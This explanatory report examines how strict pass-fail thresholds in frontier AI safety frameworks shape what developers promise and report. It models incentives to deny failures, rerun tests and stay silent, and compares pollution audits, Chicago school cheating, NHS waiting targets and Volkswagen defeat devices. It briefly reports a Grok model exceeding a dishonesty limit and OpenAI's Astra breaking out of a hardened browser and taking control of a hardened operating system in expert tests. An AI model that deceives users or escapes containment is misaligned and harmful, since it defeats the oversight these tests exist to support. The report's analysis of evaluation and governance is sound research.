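# How strict pass-fail thresholds affect AI developers' safety commitments and reporting

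## What is a pass-fail threshold for an AI model?

A pass-fail threshold for an AI model is a stated level of capability, behaviour or safeguard performance that triggers a consequence when the model reaches it or falls short of it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks like biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. A framework sets out which test results would oblige the company to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

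### From test result to consequence

A threshold is part of a conditional promise, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, a model could coach a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer that could not do both would neither release nor keep the model. A promise to stop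 training or release until the required safeguards are in place is called a pause commitment.

Part of the appeal of thresholds was political. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who thinks they will never arrive can sign the same policy, because it requires little beyond testing if the sceptic is right.

In practice, several steps come between a score and a consequence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available supporting software, so that the scores approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether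 the model has reached that level or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. If the group finds that the model has reached that level, it assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

A model at OpenAI's "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. This is a release condition, a requirement that must be met before the company may use a model internally or offer it to the public. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

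### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea to companies in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same commitments, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to define in it the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

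The signatories could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not on who should be able to assess this.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Going by METR's lists, only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three elements, and Cohere had none. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development. Naver and Nvidia each had some kind of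 halting condition but no capability threshold.

METR recorded only whether an element appears, and the wording behind a "yes" varies enormously. Six companies that had made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, still had no framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. California's legislators and the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have also written thresholds into their rules.

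### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Developers set thresholds on three kinds of measurement. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, such as troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a computer system. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives users. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against someone trying to misuse the model. The framework that xAI (2025) published in December covers all three, under the names dual-use capabilities, concerning propensities and abuse potential.

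A model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, because a high score means it could add to the danger, but it passes a safeguard test by scoring high, because a high score means the protections worked. A safeguard threshold can also be stated as a maximum failure rate. xAI, for example, requires its system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which amounts to blocking more than 95% of them. In a typical if-then framework, the developer may release a model if its capability is below the threshold *or* its safeguards are good enough for the capability it has, so a model that fails the capability test can still be released.

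Careless testing makes both capability and safeguard tests easier to pass. Weak prompting lowers the capability score, and weak attacks raise the safeguard score. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model with its refusals largely removed, because a model that knew how to build a weapon but refused to explain it would otherwise seem not to know.

### What makes a threshold strict or attributable

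Thresholds also differ in how precise they are, who runs the test, whether outsiders can check the result, and what consequences the developer faces if the model fails. These features vary independently.

A threshold can include a number and still be imprecise enough that two careful people could disagree about whether a model meets it. Magic, a small AI company, set one of its thresholds at a model that would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young. A threshold's strictness also depends on how free the developer is to weigh other evidence. OpenAI considers test scores along with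 "holistic judgment" about everything else it knows, so a model can exceed an indicative threshold without OpenAI finding that it has crossed the real one.

The developer usually runs the tests itself. OpenAI commits to bringing in outside evaluators when it decides that a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. Outsiders can check some results but not others, as with xAI's two numeric limits. The limit on restricted questions relies on an internal test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio, so outsiders have to trust the result. The limit on dishonesty relies on MASK, a published benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the benchmark and access to the model can try to reproduce the score.

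Failing a threshold can lead to anything from some extra filtering to a halt in development, and the same requirement burdens some companies more than others. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, described AI developers with fewer than 30 employees that might have to take their whole team off research to provide the required security.

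A pass-fail threshold is *strict* if it is worded precisely and the result settles whether a model passes, with little room for judgement. It is *attributable* if outsiders can trace the result to a named model and developer, so that the developer gets the credit or blame. An anonymised average across several companies could be accurate without being attributable to any of them. xAI's limit on dishonesty was both strict and attributable. In the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic needed only one comparison to show that a newly released Grok model, at 71.9%, exceeded the 50% limit. Neither definition depends on who runs the test or on the consequences of failing, though both of these affect how a developer is likely to respond.

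OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is near the other end of the scale. Its definition refers to "zero-day exploits", which are working attacks on software flaws that the makers do not yet know about.

| | OpenAI: Critical level for cybersecurity | xAI: limit on dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Dangerous capability | Behaviour |
| Where the line is | The model can, without human help, find and build zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK |
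| How the developer reaches an answer | Test scores, expert assessments and judgement | One score against one number |
| Can outsiders check? | In part; they would need to repeat expert work and agree on what counts as "many" and "hardened" | Yes, from a published score or by running the test |
| Stated consequence | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | The model does not meet the criterion for deployment |

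The verbal threshold is closer to what people fear, an AI that can break into well-defended systems by itself. The numeric one is far easier to enforce but less directly related to catastrophe, since a model that lies on 49% of the benchmark's questions is not obviously safe. Both texts can also change. The MASK limit is missing from the framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June 2026, under which the final decision reflects an "overall judgment" of the evidence. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

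### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold. Testers can fail to rule out a capability without showing that the model has it. Suppose the threshold is *T*, and testers know only that the model's capability lies between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*. They can rule the capability out if *U* < *T*, and they have shown that it is present if *L* ≥ *T*. If *L* < *T* ≤ *U*, they cannot tell whether the model reaches the threshold.

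Tests are much better at raising *L* than at lowering *U*. A model that builds a working exploit has demonstrated the skill, unless it memorised the solution from its training data. But a failure may only mean that the model needed better prompts, more tools or further training. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

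To get an upper bound on what a model can do, testers mostly rely on tasks that are easier than the real threat. Karnofsky reasons that a model that does badly on questions about biology is unlikely to be much use as an expert adviser on biological weapons. In what Painter calls an "inability argument", testers set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail, then argue that the dangerous task is harder still. Painter also warned that a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, can easily shift from making this kind of argument to merely exploring what the model does, without establishing an upper bound.

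The inability argument weakens as models improve, because passing an easy task is little evidence of whether a model can do a hard one. METR spent months designing AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and by early 2025 models were doing about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected that models might soon master even tasks that hard. One remedy is for the developer to leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the model is getting close to *T*, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

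Inconclusive test results therefore count against release if a developer must first rule the capability out, but in favour of release if it need act only once the capability has been shown to be present. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that took the more cautious reading in 2025 and added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It reported that Astra met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after expert-led tests in which the model broke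 out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. If the framework had required action only after that finding, OpenAI could have carried on as before for another 25 days.

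## Why might a strict threshold change what a developer promises and reports?

A developer that writes its own threshold decides where to set it, how hard to test the model against it, and what to publish afterwards. Failing can mean a delayed release, lost customers and bad press, which gives the developer a reason to make these decisions in its own favor. It could avoid those consequences by making a safer model, but setting a lenient threshold, testing gently or not publishing the result may be easier.

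The limit is the easiest of these to adjust in the developer's favor without dishonesty. Suppose a demanding public promise would bring the developer 20 units of benefit, because customers, recruits and governments like it, and breaking it would do the developer 100 units of harm. The promise is worth making if the developer thinks its chance of failing is below 20%. If breaking it would do 400 units of harm, the chance has to be below 5%. So the more harm a failure would do, the surer the developer will want to be of passing before it commits. It can get that assurance from a lenient limit, vague wording or a right to change the text later.

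### When a false denial pays

Now suppose the developer has made the promise, tested its model and found that the model fails, and nobody outside the company knows. The developer loses 100 if it admits the failure. If it denies the failure, it loses 400 if someone exposes the denial and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the developer loses 400*p* on average by denying the failure, which is less than it loses by admitting it whenever *p* is below 100/400, or 25%.

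| Version of the example | Cost of admitting failure | Cost if someone exposes a denial | Denial pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| Failing has harsher consequences | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| The same, but a developer caught lying also suffers those consequences | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| Exposure ruins the developer's credibility for years | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
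| Outsiders give the developer credit for candour, worth 50 | 50 | 400 | 12.5% |
| Lying troubles the staff, at a cost of 60 whether or not anyone finds out | 100 | 460 | 10% |

Harsher consequences for failing give a developer more reason to lie, unless exposure also becomes more likely or more damaging. Reputation and conscience discourage lying. If lying itself causes the developer a loss of 100 or more, because senior staff would resign before signing a false statement, then the developer never gains by denying a failure, however small the chance of exposure.

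A strict threshold that makes clear which developer failed is likely to make admitting failure more damaging. Whether it also makes a false denial more likely to be exposed depends on who can run the test. Suppose the threshold doubles the damage from admitting failure to 200 units, and an exposed denial does 400 units of damage. If only the developer can run the test and the chance of exposure is 20%, a denial does 80 units of damage on average, and the developer will be tempted to deny the failure. If anyone can run the test and the chance is 60%, the average rises to 240, so admitting failure is less damaging. Outsiders could check only one of xAI's two limits, the one on dishonesty.

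Employees can also reveal a failed test. If ten of them know about it, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling a journalist or a regulator, the chance that at least one will is 26%. In the original example, that is just high enough to make honest reporting the better choice for the developer.

### Passing by luck

A developer that never records a failure has nothing to deny. Suppose that the limit on a model's failure rate is 50%, the true rate is 55%, and the test has 100 questions. Scores will scatter around 55% with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 points. The limit is therefore one standard deviation below the truth, and a single run passes by luck about 16% of the time. (That is the normal approximation. The exact figure is 13% if a score of exactly 50 fails and 18% if it passes.)

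If the developer makes five independent runs and reports the lowest score, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.157)⁵, or about 57%. That score will average about 49%, just inside the limit. If many developers did this, their reported results would show bunching, an unusual pile-up on the passing side of a threshold.

This can happen without anyone intending it. After a failed run, engineers look for a bug in the test and usually find something to fix, but they don't look for one after a pass. Developers also have a strong incentive to rerun a failed test. If failing costs 100, another run with a 16% chance of passing is worth about 16, which is probably far more than an automated test costs.

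Scores would vary less if the same 100 questions were run again on the same model than they would across five independent runs, but changing the prompt, the scoring method or the model version brings back much of the variation. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and the best of five independent runs passes less than 0.4% of the time. A longer test doesn't help if the developer has trained the model on similar questions, or is testing for a dangerous capability and doesn't try hard to find it.

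Some developers may prefer not to test whether their models meet a strict threshold. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms As Experiments*, warned that a government already committed to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure", and so does not evaluate them realistically. A company that has announced a launch date is in a similar position.

### When the measure becomes a target

All this is gaming, which means improving the measured result without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a former adviser to the Bank of England. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for measures of the money supply that had helped to predict the economy, and those relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern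 tends to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". Similarly, a benchmark that tracks honesty well across other models may track it badly across models that developers trained to pass it.

Campbell, an American psychologist, stated a similar law in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and that this pressure also distorts the activity the number measures. His examples included American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments recorded complaints only after solving them. Burglars caught in the act could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

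Neither law predicts how bad the distortion will be. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained where it comes from and when it should be large. They started from an argument over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach whatever was on the test.

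A stripped-down version of the model has a worker who puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that it cannot. The worker's cost depends only on the total effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and the employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured work. The worker therefore chooses the efforts that maximise

α*t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An hour on either task takes the worker the same effort, but only the measured task earns a bonus, so even a small bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured one. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus (α = 0), provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of each without one. The case for rewarding the measured task weakens as the other task becomes harder to measure.

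In an AI company, the measured task might be getting a benchmark score below the limit, and the unmeasured task might be searching for failures that nobody has thought of. The harm the threshold does then depends on how much of the danger the benchmark measures and whether the same people do both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer could likewise have one team work towards the threshold and another, which gets no credit for passing it, search for unknown failures.

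### How much does silence give away?

A developer with a bad result can also publish nothing, though in theory silence should not hide the result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples, who may withhold the number of apples but may not lie about it. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised "at least three". They should likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller may as well give the true number.

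The argument carries over to failure rates. Suppose three developers have rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and readers know these figures but not which developer has which. The developer at 10% publishes its rate. Readers then know that the other two average 40%, so the developer at 30% gains by publishing too. Readers can then infer that the last developer's rate is 50%, even if it publishes nothing.

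Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman facing buyers of "extreme skepticism", who assume that any information he withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom also observed that a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed it by much. Readers of a system card that reports a pass without a score could reasonably infer that the model did not pass by much.

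These results rest on the strong assumptions that the seller knows the quality, that buyers can check any claim without expense or effort and, as Milgrom acknowledged, that buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers still withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the business. Dye's explanation was that investors do not know whether a manager who says nothing has anything to disclose.

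A small change to the example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that only half of all developers have run the test, that readers cannot tell which half, and that rates of 10%, 30% and 50% are equally common in both groups. The developers that tested and found 50% stay silent, and the other testers publish. For every silent developer that found 50%, three never tested, and their average rate is 30%. Readers therefore estimate a silent developer's rate at 35%. A tester with a rate of 30% still gains by publishing, but one with a rate of 50% looks 15 points better than it is by staying silent.

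Inconclusive tests also make it easier to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, which buyers then can't distinguish from inconclusive ones. Dangerous-capability tests are often inconclusive, so an AI developer that stays silent about a bad result could look like the many others that had no clear result to report.

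Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold results. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, argued that managers publish selectively because some disclosures reduce a firm's earnings. Details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker as well as a rival, and a developer can cite this risk whether its result is good or bad. A developer can also delay publication. *Not Only What But also When* models a manager who weighs publishing now against the chance of having something better to publish later, with drug-trial results as an example. An AI developer may face a similar choice, since it may have an improved version of its model within weeks.

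A strict threshold can remove some of this excuse for silence. If a developer has promised to run a named test and publish the score by the release date, it cannot plausibly justify silence by saying it has no result. Naming the test also limits the developer's choice of which results to show. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's results, and the salesman reports the *k* best. A sensible buyer then assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported. Few readers of a system card are likely to be that suspicious, and the developer usually has many more results than it publishes.

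Outside testing can also encourage disclosure. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors discover bad news for themselves. Managers who had been withholding moderately bad news may then release it to show that things are not as bad as investors fear.

### Tests that a developer can fake

A developer can also publish a score that is accurate for the model it tested but misleading about the model people will use. Carmakers did something like this with "defeat devices", software that reduced a vehicle's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test a regulator can design when it knows firms may fake the input at some cost. Their solution is to set the pass mark above the level the regulator really requires.

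Suppose that a regulator wants a failure rate of at most 50% but sets the pass mark at 40%, and that each percentage point of faked improvement costs the developer a tenth of what approval is worth. A developer whose model has a true failure rate of 52% would have to fake 12 points, which would cost more than approval is worth, so it does not. A developer whose model has a true rate of 46% has to fake only 6 points, so it does. Every model that meets the regulator's 50% target is approved, but those with true rates above 40% pass only because their developers fake the results.

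If faking a pass is easier, even the strictest pass mark will not deter every developer from it. The best test then approves some bad models at random, just often enough that their developers have no reason to fake a pass. If faking takes no effort, the regulator learns nothing useful unless it can detect the faking.

In the 40% example, developers report 40% for every AI model whose true rate is between 40% and 50%, so bunching alone is poor evidence that unsafe models are getting through. The theoretical model assumes that a regulator designs the test and sticks to it. A developer that writes its own test has much less reason to choose the demanding pass mark.

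### The case for strictness

The theory so far gives many reasons to distrust a strict threshold, but the alternative also has problems. Lawyers have long argued over whether to govern conduct by rules, such as a speed limit, or by standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to follow a rule when it costs them less to work out what it requires of them.

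A strict threshold is a rule in this sense, and "adequate safeguards" is a standard. Kaplow kept this distinction separate from the question of how simple or complex a law should be. A crude rule will catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, but a rule can also be detailed. A developer could combine a dozen tests into one threshold and still settle in advance what counts as a pass. The difficulty is knowing what to write. For a capability that no model has yet had, nobody can be confident which scores would indicate danger, and a threshold in the wrong place either stops harmless models or lets dangerous ones through. (Regulators weigh these two errors differently from developers.)

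Standards leave room for motivated reasoning, the habit of finding evidence for a welcome conclusion more convincing than evidence against it. Employees who have spent a year on a model and expect a rival to launch next week can decide that the model's safeguards are adequate without lying. In the reporting example, a vague threshold removes both the 100 and the 400, because the developer never has to admit a failure and nobody can prove that its claim is false. A strict threshold could lead to more lying than a vague one and still prevent more releases of dangerous models, so the number of false denials is a poor measure of a threshold.

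A clear promise is also easier for others to enforce. An employee can point out that the score is 55% and the limit is 50%, which takes less courage than telling an executive that the company's overall judgement is wrong. Journalists and critics can do the same in public, as one did with xAI's dishonesty limit. Rivals benefit too, because a company willing to hold back a risky model if its competitors do the same needs a way to check that they have.

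A strict threshold makes failure more visible, so admitting a failure does the developer more damage. The threshold therefore improves honesty only if it also raises the chance of being caught hiding a failure, and the damage from being caught, by enough to outweigh the added damage of admitting it. That is much more likely when someone other than the developer can run the test.

### Predictions

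If these arguments are right, they should show up in the record of frameworks, system cards and releases:

- Developers will set numeric limits that their models already meet or expect to meet soon. As models approach a threshold with a costly consequence, developers will soften the wording more often than they accept the consequence.

- Where developers run the tests themselves, scores will bunch just inside the limit. This would be much stronger evidence of gaming if outsiders running the same tests got worse scores.

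- Missing and late results will be far more common than provably false ones, especially where outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ran the test.

- Developers will be more candid when a bad result has no automatic consequence or does not carry their name. They should admit more in a risk report, a periodic account of the overall danger from a company's models, than in a document that has to justify a release.

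- If the case for strictness is right, developers will delay releases or add safeguards more often after failing a clear threshold than after getting worrying results under a vague one. This will be hard to see in the record, because a developer may also respond to a clear threshold by making its model safer before the test, and then there is no failure or delay to observe.

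## What have pass-fail tests done in other industries?

Governments have used pass-fail tests on factories, schools, hospitals and cars for decades. Outsiders usually see only the reported results, so they struggle to tell honest improvement from gaming. In the most useful studies, researchers repeated the measurements themselves or compared places with and without the test.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

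In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state regulator. The regulator could close a plant that broke the limits and strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the readings were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but an honest audit at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

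Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
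- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. The two sets of readings differed most for suspended particles in chimney gases, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants above the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an auditor might put a false reading to avoid attention.

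| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Bunching alone would not have proved that the auditors were lying. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants already met, but in either case the engineers' readings would have bunched under the limit too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit cost the auditors less than measuring.

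Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting better auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to the level that brought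 serious punishment, which was far above the legal limit.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Over a longer period, the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants also filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had a plausible excuse, such as a change of products, but Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding filing.

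### Schools near the pass mark

A pass mark can also distort honest work. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and in 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced another system that counted passes. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that both reforms raised reading and maths scores among Chicago pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. A school gets no credit for a pupil who improves a lot but still fails, so its teachers have a reason to concentrate on pupils who might pass.

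*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. The study used pupils' answers to each question on the city's standard tests from 1993 to 2000 to find classrooms where scores rose sharply one year and stalled or fell the next, and where many pupils had given the same unlikely run of answers. These two signs rarely occur together in classrooms without cheating. The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of cases in a simulation where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class.

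In spring 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
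| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classrooms most likely to have cheated lost their extra gains on the retest. The retest also cleared teachers whose pupils had made large gains without suspicious answers, which matters if a school system plans to discipline people based on statistical evidence.

Cheating rose after 1996, but only in low-achieving classrooms. By Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, teachers cheated on a given subject test in 1.1% of classrooms. In a classroom one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy added about 0.4 percentage points to this rate, and a rule requiring pupils to pass a test before moving up a grade added about 0.65. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat alone was enough to increase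 cheating. Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Classrooms with more than one grade, where a cheating teacher would have needed two sets of answers, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating.

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents, provide unusually clear evidence on the effect of changing who marks the papers. For years, teachers marked the exams at their own schools. In maths and science, the state required them to mark a paper again if it scored from 60 to 64, just below one of the main pass marks. The state wanted accurate scores, but a second look at narrow failures, with no second look at narrow passes, can only add to the number of passes. (Engineers who search for bugs only after a failed AI test make the same mistake.)

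Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that from 2004 to 2010, New York teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all the tests taken. The manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking narrow failures, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites.

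Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Pay and school ratings did not explain the pattern well. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. They suggest that pupils who passed this way had not learned the basics they needed for harder courses.

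### Shorter waits in English hospitals

England's hospital targets are better evidence for strict thresholds. The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge and has long rationed planned operations by making people wait, sometimes for more than two years in the early 1990s. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait of 18 months for inpatient treatment, which would fall in stages to six months by 2005. It enforced the targets through a regime that critics called "targets and terror". It published each hospital's waiting times, used them in rating hospitals from zero to three stars, and dismissed senior managers for poor results. Hospitals that did well got more freedom from central control.

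Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used quarterly data from 1997/98 to 2003/04 to compare waits in England with those in Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the regime. Relative to Scotland, the number of people in England waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the number waiting 12 months or more fell by close to 60%. The six-month limit had not yet come into force, so hospitals were doing more than moving patients from just above the current limit to just below it.

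Scotland also had a numerical limit, a guaranteed maximum wait of 12 months, but its government did not publish waits for each hospital or punish managers for missing the limit. England did both, so the study measures the combined effect of numerical limits, published results and penalties.

A comparison of two countries can't rule out every other explanation. Health spending seems to have risen faster in England, for instance, so Propper and colleagues took resources into account. The size of the effect also depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, although waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both. Their data could not show side effects. Critics of NHS targets have described ambulances queuing outside busy emergency departments, which helped hospitals meet their own target but made the ambulances late for other calls.

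Later results were much worse. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients' rights to timely care*, the NHS last met a majority of its targets in 2015 and has never met all eleven at once. The briefing attributes these failures to a focus on targets that hospitals lacked the money, capacity or efficiency to meet.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Every car model had to go through a standard driving routine in a laboratory, so carmakers could not simply invent their emissions results, but they knew the routine in advance. In 2013, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.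 The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed defeat devices, software that recognised the official emissions test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. The regulator's laboratory test could have kept passing these cars indefinitely. A different test, run under conditions the software did not recognise, exposed them.

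Carmakers also gamed the tests legally. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation compared official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars with data from everyday driving. On average, cars emitted about 9% more than the official figure in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Much of the growth in this gap came from choices the test rules left to carmakers, such as how to prepare the test vehicle. Over the same period, the average official figure fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120. With the gap added, average emissions fell only 8%, from about 185 grams per kilometre to 170.

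### Which results researchers report

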